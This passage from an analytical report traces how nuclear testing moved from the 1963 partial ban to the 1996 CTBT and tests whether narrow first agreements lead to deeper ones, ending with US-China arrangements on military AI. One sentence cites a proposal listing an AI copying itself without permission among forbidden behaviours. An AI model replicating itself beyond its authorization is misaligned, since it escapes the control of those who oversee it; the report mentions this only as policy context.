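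Small events remained hard to identify because their surface waves disappear in the background noise. Arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over several kilometres, helped with this. Analysts shift the sensors' records in time and add them together. The signal adds up while the random noise partly cancels, so N sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio by about √N, or fivefold for 25 sensors. In the 1980s researchers also learned to use high-frequency waves, which help distinguish explosions from earthquakes but fade over long distances. Recording them required stations within about a thousand kilometres of the test sites, and therefore the testing state's cooperation.

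The Group of Scientific Experts prepared for that cooperation. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, on a Swedish proposal, with seismologists from both alliances and from neutral countries. They worked out how countries could share seismic data quickly and in a common form, but did not negotiate a ban. They first tested the system in 1984, with 37 countries. Their last large trial, which began in January 1995, became the prototype for the CTBT's monitoring network. The treaty's negotiators therefore had a working design, which negotiators in 1958 had lacked.

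Legal underground tests helped seismologists check their methods against explosions whose location, and sometimes yield, they knew. Two American explosions tested Albert Latter's theory that a large cavity would muffle a bomb. In October 1964 scientists exploded 5.3 kilotons in a Mississippi salt dome, and in 1966 they exploded 0.38 kilotons in the cavity left by the first blast. The second signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. The cavity muffled the explosion, as Latter had predicted, but by less than the reduction of about 200 times implied in Kistiakowsky's briefing to Eisenhower. A comprehensive ban in 1963 would have prevented both explosions.

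Seismologists could have learned much from earthquakes and chemical explosions without nuclear tests, and the VELA programme was already under way before the Moscow talks. Better knowledge also did not bring a ban by itself. By the early 1980s, American seismologists such as Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued publicly that a network with stations inside the Soviet Union could monitor a ban down to about one kiloton, but governments still allowed themselves tests of up to 150 kilotons. Legal testing helped seismologists learn but also made it less urgent to use what they had learned, and after the mid-1970s the lack of urgency was probably the greater obstacle.

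### The moratorium of 1985 and the joint experiments

On 6 August 1985, forty years after Hiroshima, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but Reagan refused to join, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The moratorium did lead the Soviet Union to accept American seismic monitoring on its soil, which would have surprised the negotiators of 1963 because Khrushchev had refused to admit even one inspector. In July 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

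The Reagan administration's public objection was that Moscow was probably breaking the 150-kiloton limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was stuck in the Senate over such charges, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. The dispute came down to how an explosion's magnitude, m, depends on its yield in kilotons, Y. A common formula for hard rock at the Nevada site is

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

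and one for Semipalatinsk is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

The rock deep under Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the seismic waves, so a bomb exploded there registers a lower magnitude than the same bomb in Kazakhstan. At 150 kilotons, the formulas give about 5.7 for Nevada and 6.1 for Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet signal would estimate more than 400 kilotons and report a gross violation of the 150-kiloton limit, even though the test had complied with it. American agencies corrected for part of this difference, but they disagreed for years about how large the correction should be.

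In 1988 the two governments settled the matter by measuring each other's explosions. American scientists went to Semipalatinsk and Soviet scientists to Nevada for the Joint Verification Experiments, one test at each site. The Americans' preferred method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses recorded how fast it shortened. Scientists could then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock and compare it with the seismic estimates.

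In 1990 the two governments added detailed rules for measurement and inspection to both treaties. The Senate approved the treaties unanimously, and they entered into force that December. By then diplomats had spent three years working out how to verify a limit that hardly constrained anyone. The Reagan administration had insisted on settling verification before it would discuss anything stricter, and called a comprehensive ban a long-term goal.

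Zuckerman contrasted this with the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Once Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the aim, their officials wrote elaborate inspection rules in barely a year. He took this as proof that allowing inspectors had always been a political decision.

### The conference to amend the 1963 treaty

Governments without nuclear weapons meanwhile proposed using the 1963 treaty's amendment procedure to extend its ban to underground tests. In 1987 the UN General Assembly supported a conference to consider the amendment by 128 votes to 3, according to Zuckerman. The Soviet Union voted in favour, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, formally requested the conference the next year.

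The conference met in New York in January 1991. The American delegation said at the start that it would block any amendment, as the treaty entitled it to do, and Britain took the same position. After two weeks the delegates voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to let the conference's president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, continue consultations, but they never adopted an amendment.

The 1963 text let other countries raise the question of a comprehensive ban but gave Washington a veto. The veto made little difference, because the United States was refusing a comprehensive ban in every other forum as well, and a majority vote could not have made it stop testing. The campaign embarrassed the two governments and reminded them that the NPT would need extending in 1995.

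### How testing stopped

In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from two tests at Semipalatinsk. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov called on Kazakhs to protest, and within days he was leading a mass movement called Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet test sites. The Soviet government cancelled most of the tests planned there for that year. On 29 August 1991, a week after a failed coup in Moscow, Kazakhstan's president closed the site, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear explosions.

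The Soviet Union held its last test on 24 October 1990, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, extended it. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress attached a nine-month halt to a spending bill. The law allowed a small number of tests after the halt, and none after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked the halt but signed the bill. The last American test was on 23 September 1992, and the British, who tested in Nevada, had to stop as well.

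President Clinton extended the American moratorium in 1993 and decided to seek a treaty. He offered the laboratories a well-funded programme to maintain warheads through computer simulation and experiments without a nuclear explosion. This repeated the 1963 bargain, except that the laboratories were now paid to work without tests. In 1995, after an independent group of scientists advised that very small tests would add little, Clinton settled on a ban on tests of any yield.

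### The NPT deadline and the text of 1996

Negotiations on the CTBT began in Geneva in January 1994 and moved slowly until the NPT conference of April and May 1995. The nuclear powers wanted to extend the NPT indefinitely. Other countries agreed in return for a commitment to finish a comprehensive test ban "no later than 1996", the first deadline for fulfilling the promise made in 1963.

China tested three days after the conference ended, and in June President Jacques Chirac announced that France would hold a final series of tests in the Pacific. Boycotts and protests followed in many countries. France stopped after six tests, in January 1996, and China held its last test on 29 July.

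India then blocked the finished text in Geneva, where every delegation had to agree. It objected that the nuclear powers had accepted no timetable for disarmament, the same complaint Alva Myrdal and others had made about the NPT thirty years earlier. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions everywhere. It doesn't define an explosion, but the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. The monitoring network is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. There would be no limit on the number of inspections.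 If 30 of the 51 members of an executive council voted for one, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

### Which explanation the 1990s support

Disputes over verification are the weakest of the usual explanations for the 33 years between the treaties. Between 1990 and 1992 Moscow, Paris and Washington all stopped testing without inspectors or any agreed monitoring, partly because their own instruments were far better than in 1963. The United States would not have signed a permanent ban without a monitoring system, but a government that wanted to stop testing did not have to wait for one. Verification was a serious obstacle in 1963. By 1978, when Moscow had accepted monitoring stations and a form of inspection, the argument was mostly used by people who opposed a ban for other reasons.

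The US weapons laboratories delayed a ban, most clearly under Carter. They also opposed the American testing halt in 1992, but lost. Their budgets and their arguments about warhead reliability had not changed much, but the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the government had few new warheads on order for them to test.

This suggests that the laboratories' influence depended on the Cold War. The end of the Cold War is the explanation that best fits the dates, since all three halts came within about eighteen months of one another, just as the confrontation was ending. It isn't a complete explanation, because France and China kept testing until 1996, and the NPT deadline and the public reaction to the French tests turned a set of national moratoria into a treaty on time.

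The partial ban was still in force, unchanged, when testing stopped, so it did not make ending tests impossible. But it may have delayed a comprehensive ban by reducing the radiation that led people to protest. The best evidence is from Kazakhstan, where radiation from underground tests at Semipalatinsk still reached people. They protested, much as Americans had against fallout in the 1950s, and got the site closed. In Nevada the rock mostly contained the radiation, and Reagan did not change his position even though a majority of Americans favoured a ban. The freedom to protest under Gorbachev also mattered, since earlier leaks at Semipalatinsk had produced no such movement.

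The ceiling view is therefore easiest to defend in a modest form. The Cold War gave governments a reason to test, and the partial ban made testing politically easy. With more public pressure, Carter might have signed a short ban around 1979, which later presidents might or might not have renewed. The loss would then be at most about thirteen years of restraint, from 1979 to the last American test in 1992, rather than the full thirty-three from 1963 to 1996.

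### The forty-four states

The 1963 treaty entered into force two months after it was signed because it needed only three ratifications. The CTBT needs ratification from all 44 states listed in its second annex, which took part in the Geneva negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and Britain insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. The requirement gave every listed country a veto over the treaty's entry into force, and India responded that it would not sign.

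By September 2026, 188 states had signed the comprehensive test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga (Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force had not done so.

| Position on the CTBT | Required states |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
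| Ratified, then withdrew the ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The United States signed first, but on 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against, when it needed 67. Republican leaders had kept it in committee for two years and then scheduled a vote at short notice. Opponents argued, as others had in Carter's time, that small tests might escape detection and that the United States could not be sure of its ageing warheads without testing. Clinton had the support of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and offered six safeguards modelled on those of 1963. The same combination had won 80 votes in 1963, but it failed in 1999, when the Cold War was over and the parties were hostile to each other.

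Russia ratified the comprehensive ban in 2000. In November 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Putin signed a law revoking the ratification and presented the move as matching the American position. Russia remains a signatory and has said it will not test unless the United States does.

The norm against testing has still held better than the treaty's legal status suggests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. If simultaneous explosions count as one test, that makes ten tests in the thirty years since the vote, compared with more than 2,000 in the fifty years before it.

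### Accusations and threats since 2025

According to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), the first Trump administration ended American support for ratifying the CTBT and, in 2020, debated resuming nuclear tests to gain leverage in negotiations with Russia and China. In late October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, so he might have meant missiles. Statements by other members of the administration did not settle which he meant.

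Putin responded within a week by asking his ministers for proposals on preparing for tests. His defence minister advised starting preparations immediately and said Novaya Zemlya could be ready at short notice (TRT World, *Putin gears up Russia for nuclear tests after Trump vows resumption*).

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to muffle its seismic signal. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the charge, and no other government had confirmed it when the Polish institute PISM published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* in February 2026.

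Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, the treaty's monitoring organization, said its stations had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart at about that time. According to Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That threshold is about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield and a tenth of the threshold the Geneva scientists had hoped for in 1958. The June 2020 events were far below 500 tonnes.

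The seismic data cannot settle the matter. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an ordinary underground explosion of roughly 5 tons. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 70, as in Mississippi, the true yield could have been nearly 400 tons. Both estimates apply the formula well outside the range for which seismologists devised it. A small earthquake or a chemical explosion could also produce such a tremor. Inspectors might have found radioactive traces at the site, but the CTBT provides for inspections only once it is in force, and the accuser and the accused are both among the states delaying its entry into force.

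Yeaw said at the Hudson Institute in February that the United States would return to testing and that Trump would decide when. According to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*, he ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere and said the standard would be what Russia and China were allegedly doing. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) also traces Trump's order to resume testing to alleged Russian and Chinese tests. If those two countries really are holding small tests, the United States is observing a stricter limit than they are. Specialists cited in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that other countries would follow an American test and use the opportunity to catch up. The United States already has data from 1,030 tests, so its rivals would gain more from new testing than it would.

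Kimball has proposed a smaller step, technical talks among the five powers about activity at their old test sites. Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency responsible for warheads, suggested in 2023 that they use radiation detectors to monitor one another's subcritical experiments, which stop short of a chain reaction. This could be done without waiting for nine ratifications, but it would do little about a secret test elsewhere.

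So far the American government has done more to detect small nuclear tests than to conduct them. Kimball, who opposes testing, said in a September speech, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive tests, though he believed it was still exploring the option. On 1 October, Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reported that the United States had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognize a muffled nuclear test.

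As of mid-November 2026, the United States, Russia and China had not openly resumed nuclear explosions. The Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said that month that all nuclear states should strictly observe their moratoria and that Russia would respond proportionately to any test (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). He thought it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

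## When a narrow first agreement leads to a deeper one

We cannot tell from the 1963 treaty alone whether first steps usually lead to further ones, because we don't know how the Cold War would have gone without it. But economists and political scientists have studied how small measures affect support for larger ones, and other treaties also began modestly. Two of them, on biological weapons and the ozone layer, led to much stronger agreements.

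A narrow agreement can still be deep. *What Makes International Agreements Work*, a guide from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, distinguishes an agreement's breadth, the number of problems it covers, from its depth, how much it demands of the states that join. The partial test ban was narrow, and it was also fairly shallow for the United States, which had already moved most of its testing underground.

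### A model of the trade-off

A simple model can show how the same first step might help in one situation and do harm in another. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a government accepts a comprehensive deal if public grievance about the problem (G) plus the security it expects to gain (S) exceeds the cost (C), which includes the risk of cheating and the opposition at home:

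G + S > C

A narrow deal removes a share, a, of the grievance. It also lowers the cost of the next deal by an amount, d, because the two sides come to trust each other and learn to check compliance. The comprehensive deal then passes if

(1 − a)G + S > C − d.

Suppose G is 6, S is 3 and a is 0.8. A narrow deal then lowers the left side from 9 to 1.2 + 3, or 4.2.

| Cost of the comprehensive deal | Without a narrow deal | After a narrow deal |
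|---|---|---|
| 8 | passes | passes only if d exceeds 3.8 |
| 12 | fails | passes only if d exceeds 7.8 |

At a cost of 8, a government that takes the narrow deal loses a comprehensive deal it could have had, unless the narrow deal cuts the later cost by nearly half. At a cost of 12, the comprehensive deal is impossible to begin with, so the narrow deal can only help, but it has to cut the cost by about two-thirds to make the comprehensive deal possible.

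More generally, the narrow deal improves the prospects of a comprehensive one if d is greater than a times G, which is 4.8 here. The highest cost at which a comprehensive deal can pass falls from 9 to 7.2 if d is 3, and rises to 10.2 if d is 6.

A deeper agreement can also become easier or harder to reach for reasons unrelated to the first. A comprehensive ban was probably out of reach in 1963, so the partial treaty did not prevent one that summer. It could still have prevented one later, if a full ban became easier to agree on but the grievance over fallout that might have pushed governments to accept it was gone.

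The model leaves out a lot. Grievance can fade without any agreement, and each government weighs the gains and losses for itself, so a deal fails if either decides against it. A first deal can also make the next one harder to reach, as when Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs a vigorous underground testing programme, and d then has a negative part.

### Trade agreements that reduce the appeal of larger ones

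Economists have argued for decades over whether trade deals between two countries help or hinder free trade among many. *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements* (Levy, 1997) showed how a two-country deal can end support for a wider one. If the two-country deal leaves the people whose consent matters better off than worldwide free trade would, they block the larger agreement.

In his model, the voter in the middle of the electorate decides the outcome. Suppose worldwide free trade would raise this voter's income from 100 to 104. If a two-country deal has already raised it to 106, the voter will reject the wider agreement, which he or she would have accepted at 100.

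Levy found that this is most likely when the two countries have similar amounts of capital and labour. They can then sell each other more varieties of goods with little effect on wages, so voters get much of the benefit of trade.

He also concluded that a two-country deal can never increase support for worldwide free trade. The voter accepts the first deal only if it makes him or her better off, and that deal does nothing to improve the second, so d is zero in the model above. The result does not refute the stepping-stone view, which depends on the first agreement making the second easier to reach or more attractive. But it is a useful warning that a successful first agreement can reduce the demand for another simply because people like the first one.

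In *A political-economic analysis of free-trade agreements*, a comment on Levy's article, Liu found a problem with Levy's assumption about how firms produce goods and reworked the model with a different one. Models like these show what could happen under stated assumptions, but economists need other evidence to learn how often it does.

### A carbon tax and a cheaper alternative

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested a similar effect on public opinion in a 2019 study. They asked people about a carbon tax and a green energy "nudge" that would enrol households in renewable electricity unless they opted out. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, they recall the economist Richard Thaler's complaint in 2017 that critics who thought nudges displaced stronger policies could cite only an opinion article, which Loewenstein had co-written.

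In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, offering the nudge reduced support for the tax. Mother Jones' *Support for Climate Change Policies Is a Mile Wide and an Inch Deep* (2019) reports one result in which 70 per cent supported the tax when it was the only measure under discussion, and 53 per cent when the nudge was also on offer. The researchers attribute the drop to false hope that the nudge would solve the problem without much cost.

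They also found ways to prevent the loss. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax when people learned how little the nudge would do, or that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Learning about the nudge's small effect did not make people less willing to support it.

The participants were answering a survey, so no one had to pay the tax, and the choice lasted a few minutes. Mother Jones cautioned against taking the results too seriously because the samples were only moderate in size. The experiments are still better evidence of cause than the history of any treaty, because the researchers controlled what people heard.

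They apply only partly to the test ban. People who thought the 1963 treaty had slowed the arms race had a false hope, which better information might have corrected. People who had protested because of strontium in milk had no such false hope, because the treaty did end most fallout. An honest account of the treaty's limits would probably have kept fewer of them in the movement than of the first group.

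### Agreements that demand little

Supporters of gradual treaty-making often point out that states keep most of the agreements they sign, even without penalties for cheating. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states may comply because they sign treaties that require little of them. The three compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it switched to easier music.

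They define a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would have done without it. A state usually has more to gain by cheating on a deeper treaty, so the others have to threaten it with a greater loss. In their example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. To prevent cheating on a 5 per cent cut, each must threaten to suspend the agreement for two periods. Even a threat to end it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

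If this is right, a record of complying with a shallow treaty is weak evidence that states will comply with a deep one. A government that has stopped doing something it no longer needed to do has shown little about whether it would make a sacrifice. This weakens one of the main ways a first agreement is supposed to make the next one easier to reach.

US-Soviet missile limits followed the pattern for many years. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based launchers at about their existing level but let both sides add missiles on submarines. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent by 1985. The later START agreement cut warheads by 40 per cent, so the agreements seem to have deepened slowly. But the Soviet political system was changing completely by then, and Downs and colleagues doubt that earlier Soviet behaviour is a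 fair guide to what Moscow would have done without START.

Rules on oil pollution from tankers show how a weak regime can become a strong one. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Inspectors could seldom see these discharges, which were from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews no longer put it in the cargo tanks. Inspectors could check this equipment in port, and detaining a ship cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Tanker owners complied almost perfectly. The earlier agreement had done little except show governments that a rule inspectors could seldom check did not work.

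### Whether soft beginnings deepen

*The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, a paper on climate policy, describes the hopeful theory that regimes grow "broader, deeper and more fully integrated" as their members gain confidence. The theory's strongest advocates think taking part also changes what governments want, because officials who meet regularly and share information come to see the problem the same way and then ask for stricter rules. These advocates recommend letting nearly every country in, starting with soft commitments, deciding almost unanimously, and settling doubts about compliance through discussion, without penalties.

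In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs and his colleagues (1998) compared this approach with one that begins with a few willing states, strict rules and penalties, and admits others later. They examined fifty environmental agreements that were in force and signed by the United States. Fourteen had all the features of a soft start, while seven had begun with a small group and much stronger enforcement.

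| | Soft start | Small group, stronger enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agreements | 14 | 7 |
| Depth of the median agreement | lower | 53 per cent higher |
| Other result | nearly a third had achieved nothing | membership had grown by an average of 308 per cent |

The difference in depth remained after the researchers allowed for the number of members. Across the fifty agreements, depth and strength of enforcement had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom expanded the criticism of soft starts in a 2000 article.

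The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only 21 agreements, and Downs calls his measure of depth crude. He scored each agreement by how much behaviour had changed since it was signed, so his scores include changes that would have happened anyway. In their 1996 article, Downs and colleagues had accepted the situation at signing as a rough baseline when there was no reliable estimate of what states would have done without the treaty. States may also be more willing to accept strict rules and penalties on problems that are easier to solve. If so, the easier problems explain the greater depth, rather than the strict start.

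Downs also disputes the idea that governments usually change their minds because of discussion. He thinks new technology and changing prices matter more, and gives the spy satellite as an example from arms control. If he is right, a deeper agreement that follows a soft first one may result from an invention that would have made it possible anyway.

### From biological to chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 began with a choice much like the one in 1963. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and diplomats usually discussed the two together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. The Soviet Union and its allies objected that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race.

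Biological weapons were easier to give up than chemical weapons, which armies valued much more and both superpowers held in large quantities. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Moscow agreed in 1971 to deal with the two kinds of weapons separately, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following year.

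In Article IX of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the parties recognized the aim of banning chemical weapons and committed to negotiating in good faith for an early agreement. This was a clearer duty than the statement of purpose in the 1963 treaty, but it too had no deadline. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention 21 years later, in January 1993, and it entered into force in 1997. It was a much deeper agreement, requiring members to declare their stocks, destroy them under inspection, and open chemical plants to international inspectors.

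Article IX kept the subject on the agenda and gave other governments a promise to cite, but it does not explain the timing very well. American and Soviet negotiators discussed a chemical ban in the late 1970s without reaching agreement. Iraq then used poison gas against Iran from 1983 and killed thousands of Kurds with it at Halabja in 1988. Gorbachev's government accepted short-notice inspections in 1987, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. Chemical companies, which did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, helped work out how to inspect their plants.

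The first treaty also left people with the same reasons to object to chemical weapons. A ban on germ weapons clearly gave no protection against nerve gas, and the gas attack on Halabja added new victims. The partial test ban, by contrast, removed most of the fallout that had made people object to nuclear testing, so they had less reason to oppose the underground tests it still allowed.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention never became much deeper. It has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. If governments had negotiated on biological and chemical weapons together, they might have had no treaty on either for twenty years, or they might have secured inspections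 for both. Treating them separately was therefore a success for chemical weapons, though its success for biological weapons is more doubtful.

### From Vienna to Montreal

The ozone agreements are the most encouraging example of a weak beginning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the layer of ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research and share information. They accepted no limits on CFCs but asked for negotiations on limits to continue, aiming for a further agreement in 1987.

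Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996.

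Scholars disagree about how much of this the protocol caused. Downs and colleagues cite two economic analyses from 1994 that found its early effect small. One concluded that the protocol formalized reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. Most of the early cuts came before governments ratified it. They add that the biggest American producers had developed substitutes, which gave large firms such as DuPont a reason to lobby for limits on the old chemicals. The substitutes were therefore lowering the cost of an agreement before governments signed it.

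This is a strong objection to treating the first cuts as a sacrifice. It is weaker for the later cuts, which went much further and eventually covered poorer countries that had not been about to stop. Firms that expected tighter limits also had more reason to invest in substitutes, so the protocol probably made its own later stages somewhat cheaper.

The Montreal Protocol was designed to be easy to tighten. The parties had to review its limits at least every four years in light of new science. If they could not reach consensus, a qualified majority could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the change would bind all parties without further ratification. Parties also had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. The 1963 treaty, by contrast, allowed any of the three original parties to veto an amendment and did not require them to meet again.

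### What separates deepening from stalling

Histories of successful regimes make modest first agreements look more effective than they are, because nearly every demanding agreement had a modest predecessor. Finding out how often a modest agreement leads to a deeper one requires counting all the modest ones, including those that led no further. Downs's fourteen soft starts are a small attempt at such a count, but they exclude agreements that never entered into force. The cases below are not a random sample either, and they differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause.

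| First step | What people still had reason to object to | What made the next step easier | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | little fallout, though testing continued | mainly the end of the Cold War | CTBT, 1996, not in force |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | chemical weapons, which Iraq then used | Soviet acceptance of inspections, the end of the Cold War | chemical weapons ban, 1993 |
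| Vienna Convention, 1985 | all the damage to the ozone layer | substitutes for CFCs | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Oil discharge limits, 1954 | continuing pollution | equipment that inspectors could check in port | equipment rules, 1978 |

A first step seems less likely to stall when it leaves the main harm visible. The ozone and chemical weapons cases fit this, and the carbon tax experiments give it some independent support. But visible harm is not enough, because tankers kept polluting for 24 years before governments changed the rules.

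A deeper agreement also has to become less of a burden for the most reluctant party. In these cases it did, mostly because of new technology or political change outside the agreement. The first agreement may then have helped governments act quickly, since they already had a forum and people who knew the subject. This is a smaller benefit than building trust between enemies, but there is stronger evidence for it.

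Review dates and majority voting helped strengthen the ozone agreements, but they would not necessarily do the same for another treaty. The United States would not have signed a test ban in 1963 that let other countries vote to end its underground testing. Governments accept such procedures when they already expect to want stricter rules, so their presence is partly a sign that a deeper agreement was likely anyway. Governments give up less by agreeing to a fixed review date, which at least obliges officials to explain why nothing has changed.

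Starting with a few willing states is harder in arms control than in environmental policy. Downs argues that France and Germany would have integrated more slowly if they had first tried to persuade Britain, but he accepts that a small group is useful only if its members benefit substantially without the others. Two neighbours can clean up a shared river on their own, but a superpower will rarely limit its most important weapons unless its main rival does too. The rival therefore has to join from the start, and the first agreement can go only as deep as the more reluctant of the two will accept.

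## What the test ban suggests for a first narrow AI agreement

An AI agreement would need both main rivals, the United States and China, to join from the start. By late November 2026, their leaders had agreed on some principles and their officials had begun talks, but neither government had made the other a binding promise to refrain from building or using any particular kind of AI system.

### Statements, talks and proposed limits

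On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement created no legal duty and left both armed forces free to use AI in early-warning systems, in choosing targets and in every other kind of weapon.

President Trump and Xi went somewhat further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on television the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said both that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI and that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone selecting a target, but the second might not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military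 SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how it would work. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. That wording covers far more than weapons but contains no specific commitment.

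During Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, lead the dialogue as part of their trade negotiations and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dated the next session 27 November.

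On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The incident channel was less developed. When the White House announced it, the two governments had not set a starting date or said which incidents it would cover or what each side would report (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

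Others have proposed binding limits. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with means of enforcement. The organizers' examples included an AI controlling nuclear weapons, impersonating people or copying itself without permission. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined a treaty that would instead cap the computing power a developer may use to train a system.

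| Arrangement or proposal | Kind | What it restricts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | political statement | letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning, targeting and other weapons |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | talks | nothing | everything |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | spoken political understanding | starting major military operations without a human | AI advice to commanders, perhaps smaller operations |
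| Red lines, 2025 | appeal for a binding agreement | uses and behaviour that governments would have to define | everything short of those lines |
| Cap on computing power | academic proposal for a treaty | very large training runs | smaller runs, better algorithms and data |

The incident channel is more like the hotline of June 1963 than the treaty signed that August. The Lima statement resembles the UN resolution of October 1963 against nuclear weapons in orbit, because in both, governments renounced something they showed little sign of wanting. The superpowers turned that resolution into a treaty in just over three years, which is an encouraging precedent for a binding version of the Lima statement. However, governments cannot watch each other's launch procedures the way they can track objects in orbit.

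The officials and analysts quoted on these arrangements were discussing AI rather than the test ban, and Finke's survey of earlier treaties does not cover the 1963 treaty. The lessons for AI are therefore inferred from the test ban's history, and a reader may reasonably draw different ones.

### How far the comparison holds

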